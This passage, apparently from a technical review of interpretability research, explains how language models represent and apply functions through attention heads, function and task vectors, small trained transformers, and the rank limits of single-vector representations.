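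dog cat cat, pen sun sun, map key

The right continuation is again "key", but here it is the second item, B. The researchers copied head outputs from this prompt into the ABA prompt. If a head carried the word "key", nothing should change. If it carried the variable, the model's answer should shift towards "map", the second item in "key map". Copying the outputs of symbolic induction heads had this effect at the end of the prompt, and copying those of symbol abstraction heads had it at the last words of the examples. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same pattern but different answers, so that only the word changed.

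Attention patterns matched the proposal for all three groups. When Yang and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to get the same result. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads clustered mainly by variable but retained some information about the words, so the variables are not perfectly abstract.

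The symbolic induction heads appear to be function vector heads. Across the model's heads, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with function vector scores, but only 0.13 with ordinary induction scores. Both symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are in middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that the output of symbolic induction heads can be regarded as a function vector. But they computed the function vector scores on the ABA and ABB prompts, so the correlation shows that Todd and colleagues' method would select these heads for this task, not that the same heads carry functions such as "opposite of".

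If the conclusion is right, it makes the idea that function vectors are references concrete. The vector for the ABA pattern contains something like "the first item", and the retrieval heads then fetch whichever word that is. Yang and colleagues compare this to following a pointer in a computer program. Antonyms would need a different last step, because the answer is not in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights.

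### A circuit for adding one

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found an induction-like circuit for a function that changes its input. They gave models sums whose answers are all one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where 7 would continue the pattern. In Gemma 2 9B, the circuit has nearly the same structure as ordinary induction. At each wrong answer, a group of heads attends to the preceding equals sign, where the model had prepared the ordinary sum. Ye and colleagues think that these heads record the discrepancy. At the final equals sign, *function induction heads* attend to the earlier answers and carry the "add one" operation to that position.

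Six function induction heads account for the shifted answers. With 16 examples, the model gave the shifted answer 86 per cent of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those the same heads produced on correct sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. It could still add the numbers and lost only the extra operation, which is unusually clear evidence that the operation is separable from what it acts on.

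The operation was split across several heads. Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to prompts in which the model only had to repeat a number $x$. One head raised the score of $x+1$, another raised the scores of all digits greater than $x$, and others lowered the score of $x$ or $x-1$. Adding the outputs of nine heads together produced the full shift from $x$ to $x+1$.

In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while Todd and colleagues' function vector heads are all before layer 20, so the two sets don't overlap. Ye and colleagues suggest that the later heads serve the same kind of purpose but are active only when a function applies to the result of an earlier step. If so, a model doesn't use one fixed set of heads for all functions, and the ten heads that Todd and colleagues used in GPT-J are the ones that suit single-step tasks.

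### Heads for the item

Feucht and colleagues study the same division of labour by looking for heads that carry the item rather than the function. Their "dual-route" model is named after a theory of reading in which people can either sound out a word letter by letter or recognise it whole. Similarly, a language model might copy a word one token at a time or as a unit of meaning.

To tell the two routes apart, Feucht and colleagues used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which Llama 2 splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched a head's output just before the model would copy the word and measured whether this made the second token, "ax", more likely one step later. A head that only copies the next token should have little effect on "ax", so heads that made it more likely probably carry the whole word. They identified the token-copying heads separately, using random tokens.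 In Llama 2 7B, token-copying heads tend to attend to the next token to be copied, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the end of the word.

Removing token heads and removing concept induction heads had clearly different effects. Without its token heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words and give their synonyms and antonyms. Removing concept induction heads damaged those three tasks and left nonsense copying intact. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. After the same treatment, Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The difference was less clear in Pythia 6.9B, where removing token heads also damaged the tasks that depend on meaning.

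Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, tested whether a model uses an intermediate item that never appears in the prompt. Their prompts pair cities with the capitals of their countries, as in "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", where the answer is "Ottawa". The model could link Oshawa to Ottawa directly, or it could first identify the country, Canada. To find out which, Hong and colleagues ran Gemma 2 27B on prompts that required a different output, such as the telephone code of a university's country, and copied head outputs from those prompts into the prompts about cities and capitals.

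Replacing the output of one pair of heads in layer 24 with their output from a prompt about a Canadian university shifted the model towards "Ottawa", although the answer to the university prompt was a telephone code. In one such experiment, the capital of the country in the source prompt was the model's top answer more than 40 per cent of the time and among its top ten at least 73 per cent of the time. Before the replacement, that capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. These heads therefore carry the country, a primitive concept, independently of what the prompt asks about it.

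Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, distinguished prompts about capitals from prompts about telephone codes, but it is less clear that they carry a function. Their outputs hardly changed when Hong and colleagues shuffled the answers, even though the examples then showed only that the answers were capitals and no longer showed any mapping. These heads may represent the category "capital city" rather than the operation "capital of".

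With two examples, the country heads' outputs already differed somewhat between countries, but patching them had little effect. With 20, the outputs were more distinct and patching had a strong effect. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had a weaker and noisier version of the circuit and was also much less accurate on these prompts.

Hong and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to infer numerical functions from examples. In one task, the examples all added the same number $k$, and the model had to infer $k$ and add it to a new number. For each value of $k$, the researchers averaged the second attention head's output over many prompts to get a task vector. These vectors lay almost exactly on a line, in order of $k$, with over 99.9 per cent of their variance along it. Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest values of $k$ made the model add an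 intermediate number. In a similar task about points on a circle, the vectors followed a smooth curve in order of the circle's radius.

These models represent "add 4" as a point on a scale, as a model might represent a size or a temperature. This suggests some functions can have the same form as primitive concepts. But the tasks differed only in one number, and the models had only one head per layer, so they could not split a computation between heads in the same layer.

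### A category used as a test

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that list several items and ask for the one of a certain kind, such as the fruit. The condition "is a fruit" is a *predicate*, a function that returns true or false for each item. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a small set of *filter heads* in the middle layers applies the predicate.

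The mechanism relies on the way every attention head decides where to attend. The head computes a query vector $q$ at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one, by multiplying the state $h_i$ there by a matrix $W_K$. The attention score is the dot product of the two:

$$s_i = q \cdot W_K h_i$$

In a filter head, the query at the end of the prompt encodes the predicate, and the keys encode what each item is. If the task is to find a fruit, the query gives "apple" a higher score than "bus", so the head attends to "apple".

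Sharma and colleagues took queries from a prompt about fruit and inserted them into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in another list. With 79 heads patched, the model preferred the fruit to every other item in 86.3 per cent of cases. The queries also worked across languages and list formats. The same heads reached 83.6 per cent when the predicate was a person's profession and 50.4 per cent for nationality, but only 4.1 per cent for words that rhyme. Swapping the keys of two items made the model choose the wrong one in 78.3 per cent of cases, which confirms that the keys describe the items. When the researchers added the queries for two predicates, such as "is a fruit" and "is a vehicle", the model selected items that met either one in 65 per cent of cases.

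The distinction between a function and a primitive concept is less clear in the filter heads, because the query for "is a fruit" also detects the concept of fruit. Sharma and colleagues took such queries from one filter head and used them to classify 238 objects into 16 categories without any training, assigning each object to the category whose query gave the highest dot product. The vector may therefore be little more than a representation of "fruit" that acts as a function because the head compares it with every item.

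Inserting the queries of function vector heads in the same way worked in only 0.2 per cent of cases, and inserting those of concept induction heads worked in 8 per cent. Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that filter heads are a separate kind of head. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because researchers selected the other heads for their outputs, and a head can have an informative output without an informative query.

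### What removing heads can and can't show

Ablation shows that a model needs a head for a task, but not what the head contributes. Feucht and colleagues found that removing function vector heads harmed translation about as much as removing concept induction heads did. Translating a word requires both its meaning and the output language, so losing either causes a similar drop in accuracy. They could separate the two only by patching.

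Even the separation between function vector heads and concept induction heads depends on the prompts. Patching function vector heads from Spanish–Italian prompts into Japanese–Chinese prompts did not switch the answers to Italian. Patching concept induction heads worked least well on the language pairs where patching function vector heads worked best. The evidence for two independent parts would be stronger if both kinds of patching worked well on the same prompts.

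A small drop after ablation doesn't show that a head is unused either, because the model may have another way to do the task. Removing the filter heads reduced accuracy at picking an item to 22.5 per cent on questions the model had previously answered correctly. Accuracy at counting the matching items stayed at 89.8 per cent, so counting must rely partly on something else. When the question comes before the list, the model mostly doesn't use the filter heads. Instead, it marks each matching item as it processes the list, and Sharma and colleagues could cause wrong answers by adding the mark to an item that didn't match. Similarly, Yin and Steinhardt's ablations show that larger models can do the tasks tested without most of their induction heads, but those heads may still contribute when they are intact.

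The evidence supports a division between heads that apply an operation and heads that supply the item it acts on, although the division is not strict, since one head topped both of Feucht and colleagues' rankings. It is doubtful that this division follows the distinction between functions and primitive concepts. In most of these experiments the function was the operator and the primitive concept was its argument, so the heads could be specialised for the role of operator or argument rather than for the kind of object. The main exception is the work on filter heads, where an ordinary category serves as the operator. Concept induction heads had little effect there, which suggests that the role matters more than the kind of object.

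## Small models trained on known functions

Researchers don't know in advance which functions a pretrained language model has learned, or in how many ways it can compute each one. They can avoid this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on functions they define themselves. They then know every function in the task, which combinations the model has seen, and the right answer for every input. A model with two to four layers also has few enough attention heads that researchers can test each one and trace a computation from the input tokens to the output.

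Results from these small models may not carry over to large ones. Training on one artificial task puts little pressure on a model to develop representations that it could share between tasks, whereas a language model has to switch between thousands of functions based on a few words. Studies of small models can show what transformers are able to learn, but GPT-J or Llama may have learned something different.

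Small models sometimes form vectors for functions. Hong and colleagues trained models that represented "add $k$" as a point on a line. But two studies from 2026 traced circuits that apply a function without relying on such a vector.

### A function made of positions

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, trained a transformer on puzzles in which the symbols change their meaning from one prompt to the next. Each prompt starts with a question, followed by the definitions needed to answer it:

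`A S B | A=red | B=blue | D=pink | B S D=pink blue pink`

A, B and D stand for colours, and S is a function that arranges the colours of its two arguments in some order. The model has to infer the order from the single example at the end, in which "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". B is blue and D is pink, so S puts the second argument's colour before and after the first's. Since A is red, the answer for "A S B" is "blue red blue".

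In another prompt, S might stand for a colour or for a function with a different order. The weights therefore can't store what S means, and the model has to infer it from each prompt. Each prompt defined three or four colours and two to four functions, some of which took only one argument, and the answers were two to five colours long.

The model has an encoder, which processes the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which produces the answer one colour at a time and can attend to the encoder's states. Each half has two layers with eight attention heads per layer. Tang and colleagues trained the model for 50 passes over 10,000 prompts. It then correctly answered 94 per cent of 2,000 test prompts with new combinations of definitions.

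To find the circuit, they started with the decoder head that contributed most to the score of the right colour, and used ablation to find out which earlier heads supplied its inputs. They describe the circuit in three stages, which work as follows on the example above:

- **Unbind.** In the definition of S, one encoder head makes the first "pink" attend to D, and another makes it attend to S. The positions of D and S together show that D is the third symbol in "B S D". In the same way, the "blue" in the definition gets the information that its symbol comes first.
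- **Rebind.** Another encoder head makes the B in "B=blue" attend to the B in the question, which is the third symbol there. A further head passes this place on to the neighbouring "blue". The "red" in "A=red" likewise gets the place "first" from A.
- **Produce.** At the start of the answer, a decoder head attends to the first colour in the definition of S, which is pink, and picks up the place "third". The output head then attends to the colour whose symbol is third in the question and copies it into the answer.

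The decoder repeats the last stage for each colour in the definition:

| Colour in the definition | Place of its symbol | Symbol in that place in the question | Colour in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| pink | third | B | blue |
| blue | first | A | red |
| pink | third | B | blue |

The circuit uses only the position of pink's symbol, so pink itself never reaches the answer. This is why S works on any pair of colours. The separation of position from content resembles the roles and fillers that Zhang and McCoy used to describe the states of large models.

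Tang and colleagues tested the circuit by swapping the position information of A and B at the start of the rebinding stage and leaving the rest unchanged. If the circuit works as they describe, the swap should mark "red" as third and "blue" as first. The output head's attention shifted to the wrong colour, as predicted, and shuffling the positions at random did not have this effect. But the model still answered 76 per cent of questions correctly. Two other decoder heads do a similar job to the output head, and removing any single head did little harm. The circuit is therefore one of several routes to the answer. The analysis also left out the MLP layers, which might help compare the positions of D and S.

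A second model, with three encoder and three decoder layers, had nearly the same set of heads and handled functions of up to five arguments with 96 per cent accuracy. However, the circuit is specialised. Accuracy fell to chance when the question was written as "S A B" instead of "A S B".

### Looking for a vector that stands for S

Tang and colleagues contrast this circuit with function vectors. They trained linear probes to identify the function from the residual stream and from the vectors inside the attention heads, at every token position. The probes did no better than chance, so Tang and colleagues conclude that the model stores no explicit function vector.

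This result is puzzling. If the probes were trained to predict the symbol, they should have succeeded at the symbol's own token. If they were trained to predict the order of the colours, they should have done slightly better than chance at the start of the answer, where the state encodes the position of the first colour. Predicting the whole order is hard, since two arguments and two to five colours allow up to 60 orders. The safest reading is that no single state contains the complete order in a form that a linear probe can extract. The information is spread over the colours in the definition, and the decoder retrieves it one piece at a time.

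### Routing values to an adder

Every colour in those answers already appears in the prompt, so the model only has to copy colours into the right order. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies a task in which the model also has to compute something new. Each prompt assigns numbers to variables and ends with a sum to complete, as in "a = 42, f = 17, a + 19 =". The sums are modulo 59, so the numbers start again at 0 after 58 and the answer here is 2 instead of 61. The model has two layers with one attention head each, and its only MLP is at the end of the second layer.

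In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the state at 42 records that 42 belongs to a. The final equals sign attends to the two operands, a and 19. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to 42, because its recorded variable matches the a in the sum, and to 19, which the prompt gives directly. The head adds transformed copies of both numbers to the residual stream, and the MLP turns their sum into the answer:

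$$\text{scores} = W_U \, \mathrm{MLP}\big(O(42) + O(19)\big)$$

Here $O$ is the transformation that the head applies to whatever it copies, and $W_U$ is the output layer. Exoo and colleagues calculated this expression for all 3,481 pairs of numbers, bypassing the routing, and got the right sum for 99.94 per cent of them. The state entering the MLP was also nearly the same whether an operand appeared in the prompt as a number or as a variable, so the same adder serves both kinds of prompt.

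Linear probes confirmed that attention delivers the operands to the MLP, which adds them. Probes trained to predict the model's answer failed on states from before the MLP but succeeded on states from after it.

The MLP adds by treating numbers as angles. For operands $n$ and $m$, the input to a typical neuron is close to

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{59} n + \alpha\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{59} m + \beta\right)$$

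where $k$ is a whole number that sets the neuron's frequency, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Call the two angles $u$ and $v$. A nonlinear function of this sum can mix the two operands. Squaring it, for example, produces the term $2 \cos u \cos v$, which equals $\cos(u+v) + \cos(u-v)$. The angle $u+v$ depends only on $n + m$ and comes back to the same point every 59 steps, as addition modulo 59 requires. By combining many such neurons, the model can pick out the right sum.

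The model learned to add plain numbers during the first 5,000 training steps. The routing for variables then became effective suddenly, within about 100 steps, and fed its results into the existing adder. Exoo and colleagues had excluded about 30 per cent of number pairs from training in every form, and the model got 99.4 per cent of those sums right. It also scored 99.6 per cent on sums with variables in positions where it had never seen them. Their detailed analysis covers a single training run, although a second run went through similar phases.

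### Functions without a vector

These two studies support the idea that a function can exist as a circuit alone. S is a pattern of routing, and addition modulo 59 is a calculation stored in the weights. Neither function requires a vector that represents it as a whole.

But both tasks make such a vector unnecessary. Addition is the only operation in Exoo and colleagues' task, so their model never has to represent "add" as distinct from another operation. Tang and colleagues' model does have to distinguish between functions, but the definitions stay in the prompt, where the decoder can attend to them at each step. Hong and colleagues' models had to infer $k$ from examples. A vector may therefore form when a model has to condense evidence about a function before applying it. This is a guess based on three small experiments that differ in many other ways, but it would explain why function vectors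 appear in language models that learn a task from examples.

Routing can also leave a readable trace outside the residual stream. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, rewrite the output of an attention layer at position $q$ as

$$\sum_k \Big( \sum_h a_{h,q,k} \, M_h \Big) x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the state at position $k$, $M_h$ is the matrix with which head $h$ transforms what it copies, and $a_{h,q,k}$ is that head's attention from $q$ to $k$. The expression in brackets is a single matrix, mixed from the matrices of all the heads. With two heads, attention weights of 1 and 0 apply $M_1$ to $x_k$, weights of 0 and 1 apply $M_2$, and weights of one half each apply their average. The list of attention weights, with one number per head, therefore specifies an operation.

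Schug and colleagues trained transformers to infer logical functions from examples. Each function combined several terms, and they kept some combinations out of training. A linear classifier could identify the terms of these unseen functions using only the attention weights at the final token. The function is therefore represented by a vector of attention weights, which a search limited to the residual stream could miss.

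*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) provides evidence for vectors in the ordinary sense. It mainly studies plain MLPs, which have no attention, on tasks that each combine a few modules from a fixed set. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks generalised to new combinations. A linear decoder could recover the modules of an unseen task from the hidden states, accounting for 90 to 99 per cent of the variance. This worked even when the network had to infer the task from examples, although the same kind of decoder couldn't recover the modules from the examples themselves.

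The modules in these experiments stay the same throughout training, so the weights can store them and the hidden state only has to indicate which ones to use. "Opposite of" in a language model is more like one of these modules than like S, whose meaning changes with every prompt. The failure to find a vector for S is therefore weak evidence about how language models represent "opposite of".

### Reusing functions in new combinations

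A model that represents a function as a reusable object should be able to apply that function in combinations it has never seen. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three-layer GPT-2-style models. Each prompt names a sequence of functions and gives the letters to apply them to. *Direct* models learn to produce only the final result, while *step-by-step* models learn to write out the result of every function.

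One set of experiments used six functions that replace each letter according to a random lookup table. Direct models learned the training sequences of functions and could apply them to new strings, but they scored exactly zero on unseen sequences, even those with only two functions. Step-by-step models, which applied the functions one at a time, were almost perfect on unseen sequences. Each function had its own token, and thus its own embedding vector, as in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), the source of the lookup tables. Having its own vector was therefore not enough to make a function reusable within a single pass.

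Direct models did much better with six ordinary string operations, such as sorting letters, keeping only the vowels and finding the most frequent letter. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to *composition equivalence*, where different sequences of functions can have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then finding its most frequent letter gives the same result as the reverse order. A model that has learned one order can pass a test on the other without combining the functions.

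To measure the effect, they grouped the 720 possible orders of the six operations into classes of equivalent sequences. They then varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training set:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

However, two sequences counted as equivalent if their outputs matched on as few as 1 per cent of random inputs, or if a chain of such matches connected them. When Pruthi and colleagues required matches on 95 per cent of inputs, accuracy was 84 per cent even with no shared classes. They attributed this to weaker equivalences that the stricter threshold missed, but the models may also be generalising to functions that partly resemble those in training. The classes also tend to differ in their final operations,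 so separating them changes which operations come last in the training sequences. The zero score on lookup tables has neither problem, so it is stronger evidence that direct models learn whole sequences rather than reusable parts.

*Module coverage* also predicted success. It concerns how similarly the training and test sets distribute functions over the positions in a sequence. Pruthi and colleagues measured the mismatch as

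$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j) \,\|\, P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of positions, $T_j$ is the function in position $j$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that position 1 contains "sort" in 90 per cent of training sequences and "shift" in the rest, and that the test set reverses these shares. That position then contributes a divergence of $0.1 \ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 \ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 1.76$. With identical shares, it would contribute zero.

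As this mismatch grew, accuracy fell steadily in both direct and step-by-step models. These models seem to learn functions that are partly tied to the positions where they appeared in training, whereas `sort` in a program does the same thing wherever it is called. Pruthi and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show how the models represent the functions internally. Fine-tuned versions of the pretrained Gemma 3 1B also did better when the training and test sets shared more equivalence classes.

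### A measure of consistent operations

An internal measure might show whether a model has learned a reusable operation. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose one based on the *homomorphism*, a map that preserves operations. If a model's states preserve the operation "twice", then one rule should take the state for "jump" to the state for "jump twice" and the state for "walk" to the state for "walk twice". An and Du fit such a rule, $g_m$, for each modifier $m$ and measure how far it misses:

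$$\mathrm{HE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, d\big(\Phi(m(e)),\; g_m(\Phi(e))\big) \big]$$

$\Phi(e)$ is the model's state for an expression $e$ such as "jump", and $d$ is the mean squared error. A low error would mean that "twice" transforms states consistently, whether or not it has its own vector.

An and Du trained four-layer transformers on commands such as "jump twice", whose correct output is "jump jump", and inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands. With more of these words, the homomorphism error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on longer, unseen commands fell from about 47 to 42 per cent. A curve fitted to these results explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. They also trained models to keep the homomorphism error low, which improved accuracy on unseen commands by a statistically significant amount ($p = 0.023$).

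The range of accuracy is narrow, and no setting produced a model that handled the unseen commands well. There is also a problem with the measure. An and Du define the state for a combined expression as the average of the states for its parts:

$$\Phi(m(e)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(e) + \Phi(m)\big)$$

When models are trained to reduce the error, the fitted rule receives both $\Phi(e)$ and $\Phi(m)$, so it could bring the error to zero by averaging them, whatever the model had learned about "twice". The measure may be tracking something simpler, such as how much the meaningless words disturb the model's states.

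### How to test for this in large models

Large models also use routing, as in Sharma and colleagues' filter heads and Yang and colleagues' retrieval heads. But in both cases a vector determines what the head attends to. It is still unclear whether large models also have functions that no single vector represents.

To test whether a large model handles an invented rearrangement such as S by routing, researchers could give it S and a familiar function such as "opposite of" in the same format. This experiment is only a proposal. They would build a function vector for each function and insert it into a prompt that contains neither examples nor a definition. They would also swap the position information of the arguments, as Tang and colleagues did. If the vector for opposites worked and the one for S failed, while the swap changed the answers for S as predicted, the model would be handling S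 by routing. If the vector for S also worked, the large model would be condensing into one state the information that the small model leaves spread over the prompt.

Because the vector for S could fail just by coming from the wrong token, researchers would also need to identify the channel that carries the routing information. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) shows how this could be done for copying, where previous-token heads and induction heads pass information through a shared low-dimensional subspace. Removing this subspace from the attention calculation and keeping only it changed the model's accuracy sharply in opposite directions. If places such as "first" and "third" have a similar subspace in a large model, removing it should disrupt S and leave "opposite of" largely intact.

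To test for a function stored in the weights, researchers could instead remove from the residual stream every direction that distinguishes antonym prompts from prompts for other tasks, then check whether the model still gives opposites. If it did, the function would not depend on a vector that linear methods can find. They should first confirm that the procedure can remove a function from a model known to represent functions as vectors, such as one of Hong and colleagues' models.

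## How much of a function fits in one vector

A vector in GPT-J's residual stream consists of 4,096 numbers. That is ample for a value such as "Paris", but a function has to specify an output for every input. A linear map, one of the simplest functions of a vector, computes each output number as a weighted sum of the input numbers, so it needs a weight for every pair of input and output numbers. For GPT-J, these weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of about 16.8 million numbers, and a single vector can hold only one row of it.

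This count limits what a vector can contain but hardly limits what it can refer to, because a reference only has to pick out one of the mappings in the weights. The tasks one vector can and can't make a model perform are therefore evidence about whether function vectors contain mappings or refer to them.

### Rank

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. Suppose that a model has only two dimensions, and that the letter "a" is the vector (1, 0) and "A" is (0, 1). Both of these matrices turn "a" into "A":

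$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad S = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

$P$ sends "A" to zero, and all its outputs lie on the vertical axis, so its rank is one. $S$ also turns "A" back into "a". Its outputs can point anywhere in the plane, so its rank is two.

Every rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, $u$ and $v$. Applied to a state $s$, it gives

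$$W s = u v^\top s = (v \cdot s)\, u$$

A rank-one map takes an input $s$ and returns $u$ scaled by how far $s$ extends along $v$. In GPT-J, $u$ and $v$ together have 8,192 numbers, so a rank-one map, unlike a full-rank one, comes close to fitting in one vector.

### A task vector as one blended example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt. They call this the linear combination conjecture. For the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night", the vector would act like one pair whose input mixes "hot", "up" and "day" and whose output mixes "cold", "down" and "night".

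They derive the idea from a simplified transformer with *linear attention*, which leaves out the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one, and with no MLP layers. Each training prompt has its own random matrix $W$. The prompt shows $n$ examples $y_i = W x_i$, and the model has to predict the output for a new input $x_{\text{test}}$. If each position in the prompt holds an input and its output side by side, the best single layer computes

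$$\hat{y} = W' x_{\text{test}} \qquad \text{with} \qquad W' \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

One step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from a matrix of zeros, gives this estimate. Each example adds one outer product, which has rank one, so ten examples can produce a matrix of rank ten.

In a real prompt, the input, the arrow and the output are separate tokens. Dong and colleagues represent the arrow as an empty position, filled with zeros. They prove that the training loss then has critical points, settings of the weights at which it has no slope, with a particular structure. In these settings, the first layer joins each input to its output and also writes a blend of all the examples into each arrow:

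$$z = \Big( \sum_i \beta_i x_i,\; \sum_i \beta_i y_i \Big)$$

The blend forms at the arrow because that position is empty. With no content to match, attention there depends only on position, so the arrow can gather something from every example. The blends don't make this model more accurate, since it predicts equally well from prompts without arrows. They become useful when training randomly deletes tokens, because they back up examples that might be lost.

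If someone inserts $z$ into a prompt that contains only a query, the model treats it as the only example, and the estimate becomes

$$W' \propto \Big( \sum_i \beta_i y_i \Big) \Big( \sum_j \beta_j x_j \Big)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, and it no longer records which output belongs to which input. Take the examples "a → A" and "b → B", with equal weights and all four vectors at right angles to each other. Kept separate, the examples give a matrix that turns "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", whereas blending them gives a matrix that turns both inputs into the sum of "A" and "B".

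Experiments on real language models support part of the conjecture. Dong and colleagues measured which attention links mattered most for the answer and found that the final arrow drew on all the example answers at layer 12, just before the layer where task vectors worked best. Altering one example at a time also changed the vector roughly as the theory predicts, with later examples having more effect. This supports the claim that a task vector forms as a mixture of examples, but doesn't show whether it then acts as a single example.

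### Why one example can't work in both directions

If a task vector did act as a single example, it could not make a model swap two things. Suppose that a rank-one matrix $W = uv^\top$ has to send $x$ to $y$ and also send $y$ back to $x$:

$$(v \cdot x)\, u = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad (v \cdot y)\, u = x$$

Both $x$ and $y$ are then multiples of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Since $Wx = cx$, applying $W$ to $y$ gives $c^2 x$. This has to equal $x$, so $c$ is either 1 or −1, and

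$$y = x \qquad \text{or} \qquad y = -x$$

The matrix can copy a vector or reverse it, but it can't exchange any other pair.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama 7B by combining familiar tasks with their inverses. In the two-way version of capitalising, a prompt might be "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", with "d" as the right answer. The actual prompts had ten examples each. They inserted the task vector into a prompt with no examples, replacing the state at the arrow.

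| Task | Vector, forwards | Vector, backwards | Vector, two-way | Examples, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |
| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 43% | 64% |
| "Go" and "going" | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| "Go" and "went" | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| "Go" and "gone" | 82% | 65% | 33% | 55% |
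| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Copying a letter | | | 98% | 100% |
| Antonyms | | | 73% | 83% |

The vectors did well when a task ran in only one direction, whichever it was, and badly when the query determined the direction. In the upper- and lower-case task, the vector led to the right letter but not reliably to the right case. The exceptions were copying and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues match to the two cases the proof allows, $y = x$ and $y = -x$. Three of the two-way tasks are weak evidence, because Llama got only 52 to 55 per cent right even with the examples in the prompt.

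Dong and colleagues describe the failures as close to random guessing, and the accuracy figures support this. If each vector applied either direction with equal probability, and performed it as well as the corresponding one-way vector, average accuracy over the eight failed tasks would be 42 per cent. The two-way vectors' actual average was also 42 per cent, compared with 69 per cent when the examples were in the prompt. The vectors seem to have retained the knowledge and skill needed for both directions and lost only the rule for choosing between them.

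### A simpler explanation for the coin toss

This result could also come from how Dong and colleagues extracted the vectors. Like Hendel and colleagues, they recorded each vector at the arrow after a different query from the one being tested. If the original query was "D", the vector might already encode "make it lower case", which would be the wrong instruction for the new query "b". With queries drawn from both sides of the mapping, the encoded instruction would suit the new query about half the time.

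A vector taken from the middle layers after an English query in a two-way translation task could well contain "into French". When Dumas and colleagues copied middle-layer states in Llama 2 7B, the target language of the translation carried over, and Dong and colleagues' vectors worked best at about the same depth.

This explanation also accounts for the exceptions. Finding the opposite of "happy" requires the same instruction as finding the opposite of "sad", so it doesn't matter which word ended the extraction prompt. The same is true of copying. To decide between the two explanations, researchers could sort the vectors by which side the extraction query came from. If vectors taken after English queries always translated into French, and those taken after French queries always translated into English, the failure would come from the choice of direction, not from rank.

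Adding more vectors tests the conjecture more directly, since several blended examples should allow a higher rank. Dong and colleagues gave Llama 13B prompts with one to four examples and inserted a separate task vector at every arrow, instead of only the last. Accuracy on the two-way tasks rose by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points, with four examples raising it from 70.4 to 72.5. In Pythia 12B the gain was less than one point. These differences are about as large as the variation between trials. They suggest that the earlier arrows contribute little because each can attend only to the examples before it, a restriction their linear model omits. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment still gives the conjecture little support.

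### What the proof leaves out

Taken literally, the rank-one limit rules out more than two-way tasks. Every output of a rank-one map lies on a single line, so its top-ranked word can only be the one that best matches $u$ or the one that best matches $-u$. Such a map could produce at most two capitals. Yet the one-way vectors in the table capitalise letters and translate words, in most cases with 70 to 99 per cent accuracy.

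The same problem undermines the explanation for antonyms. The proof considers only one pair of words, for which a rank-one matrix can reverse a direction. But a rank-one matrix that reverses the line through "hot" and "cold" sends anything at right angles to that line to zero. To reverse "big" and "small" as well, or to copy 26 different letters, the matrix needs a higher rank, unless all the words lie on the same line. The vector for "cold" is also unlikely to be the negative of the vector for "hot", since both words are adjectives for temperature and must have much in common.

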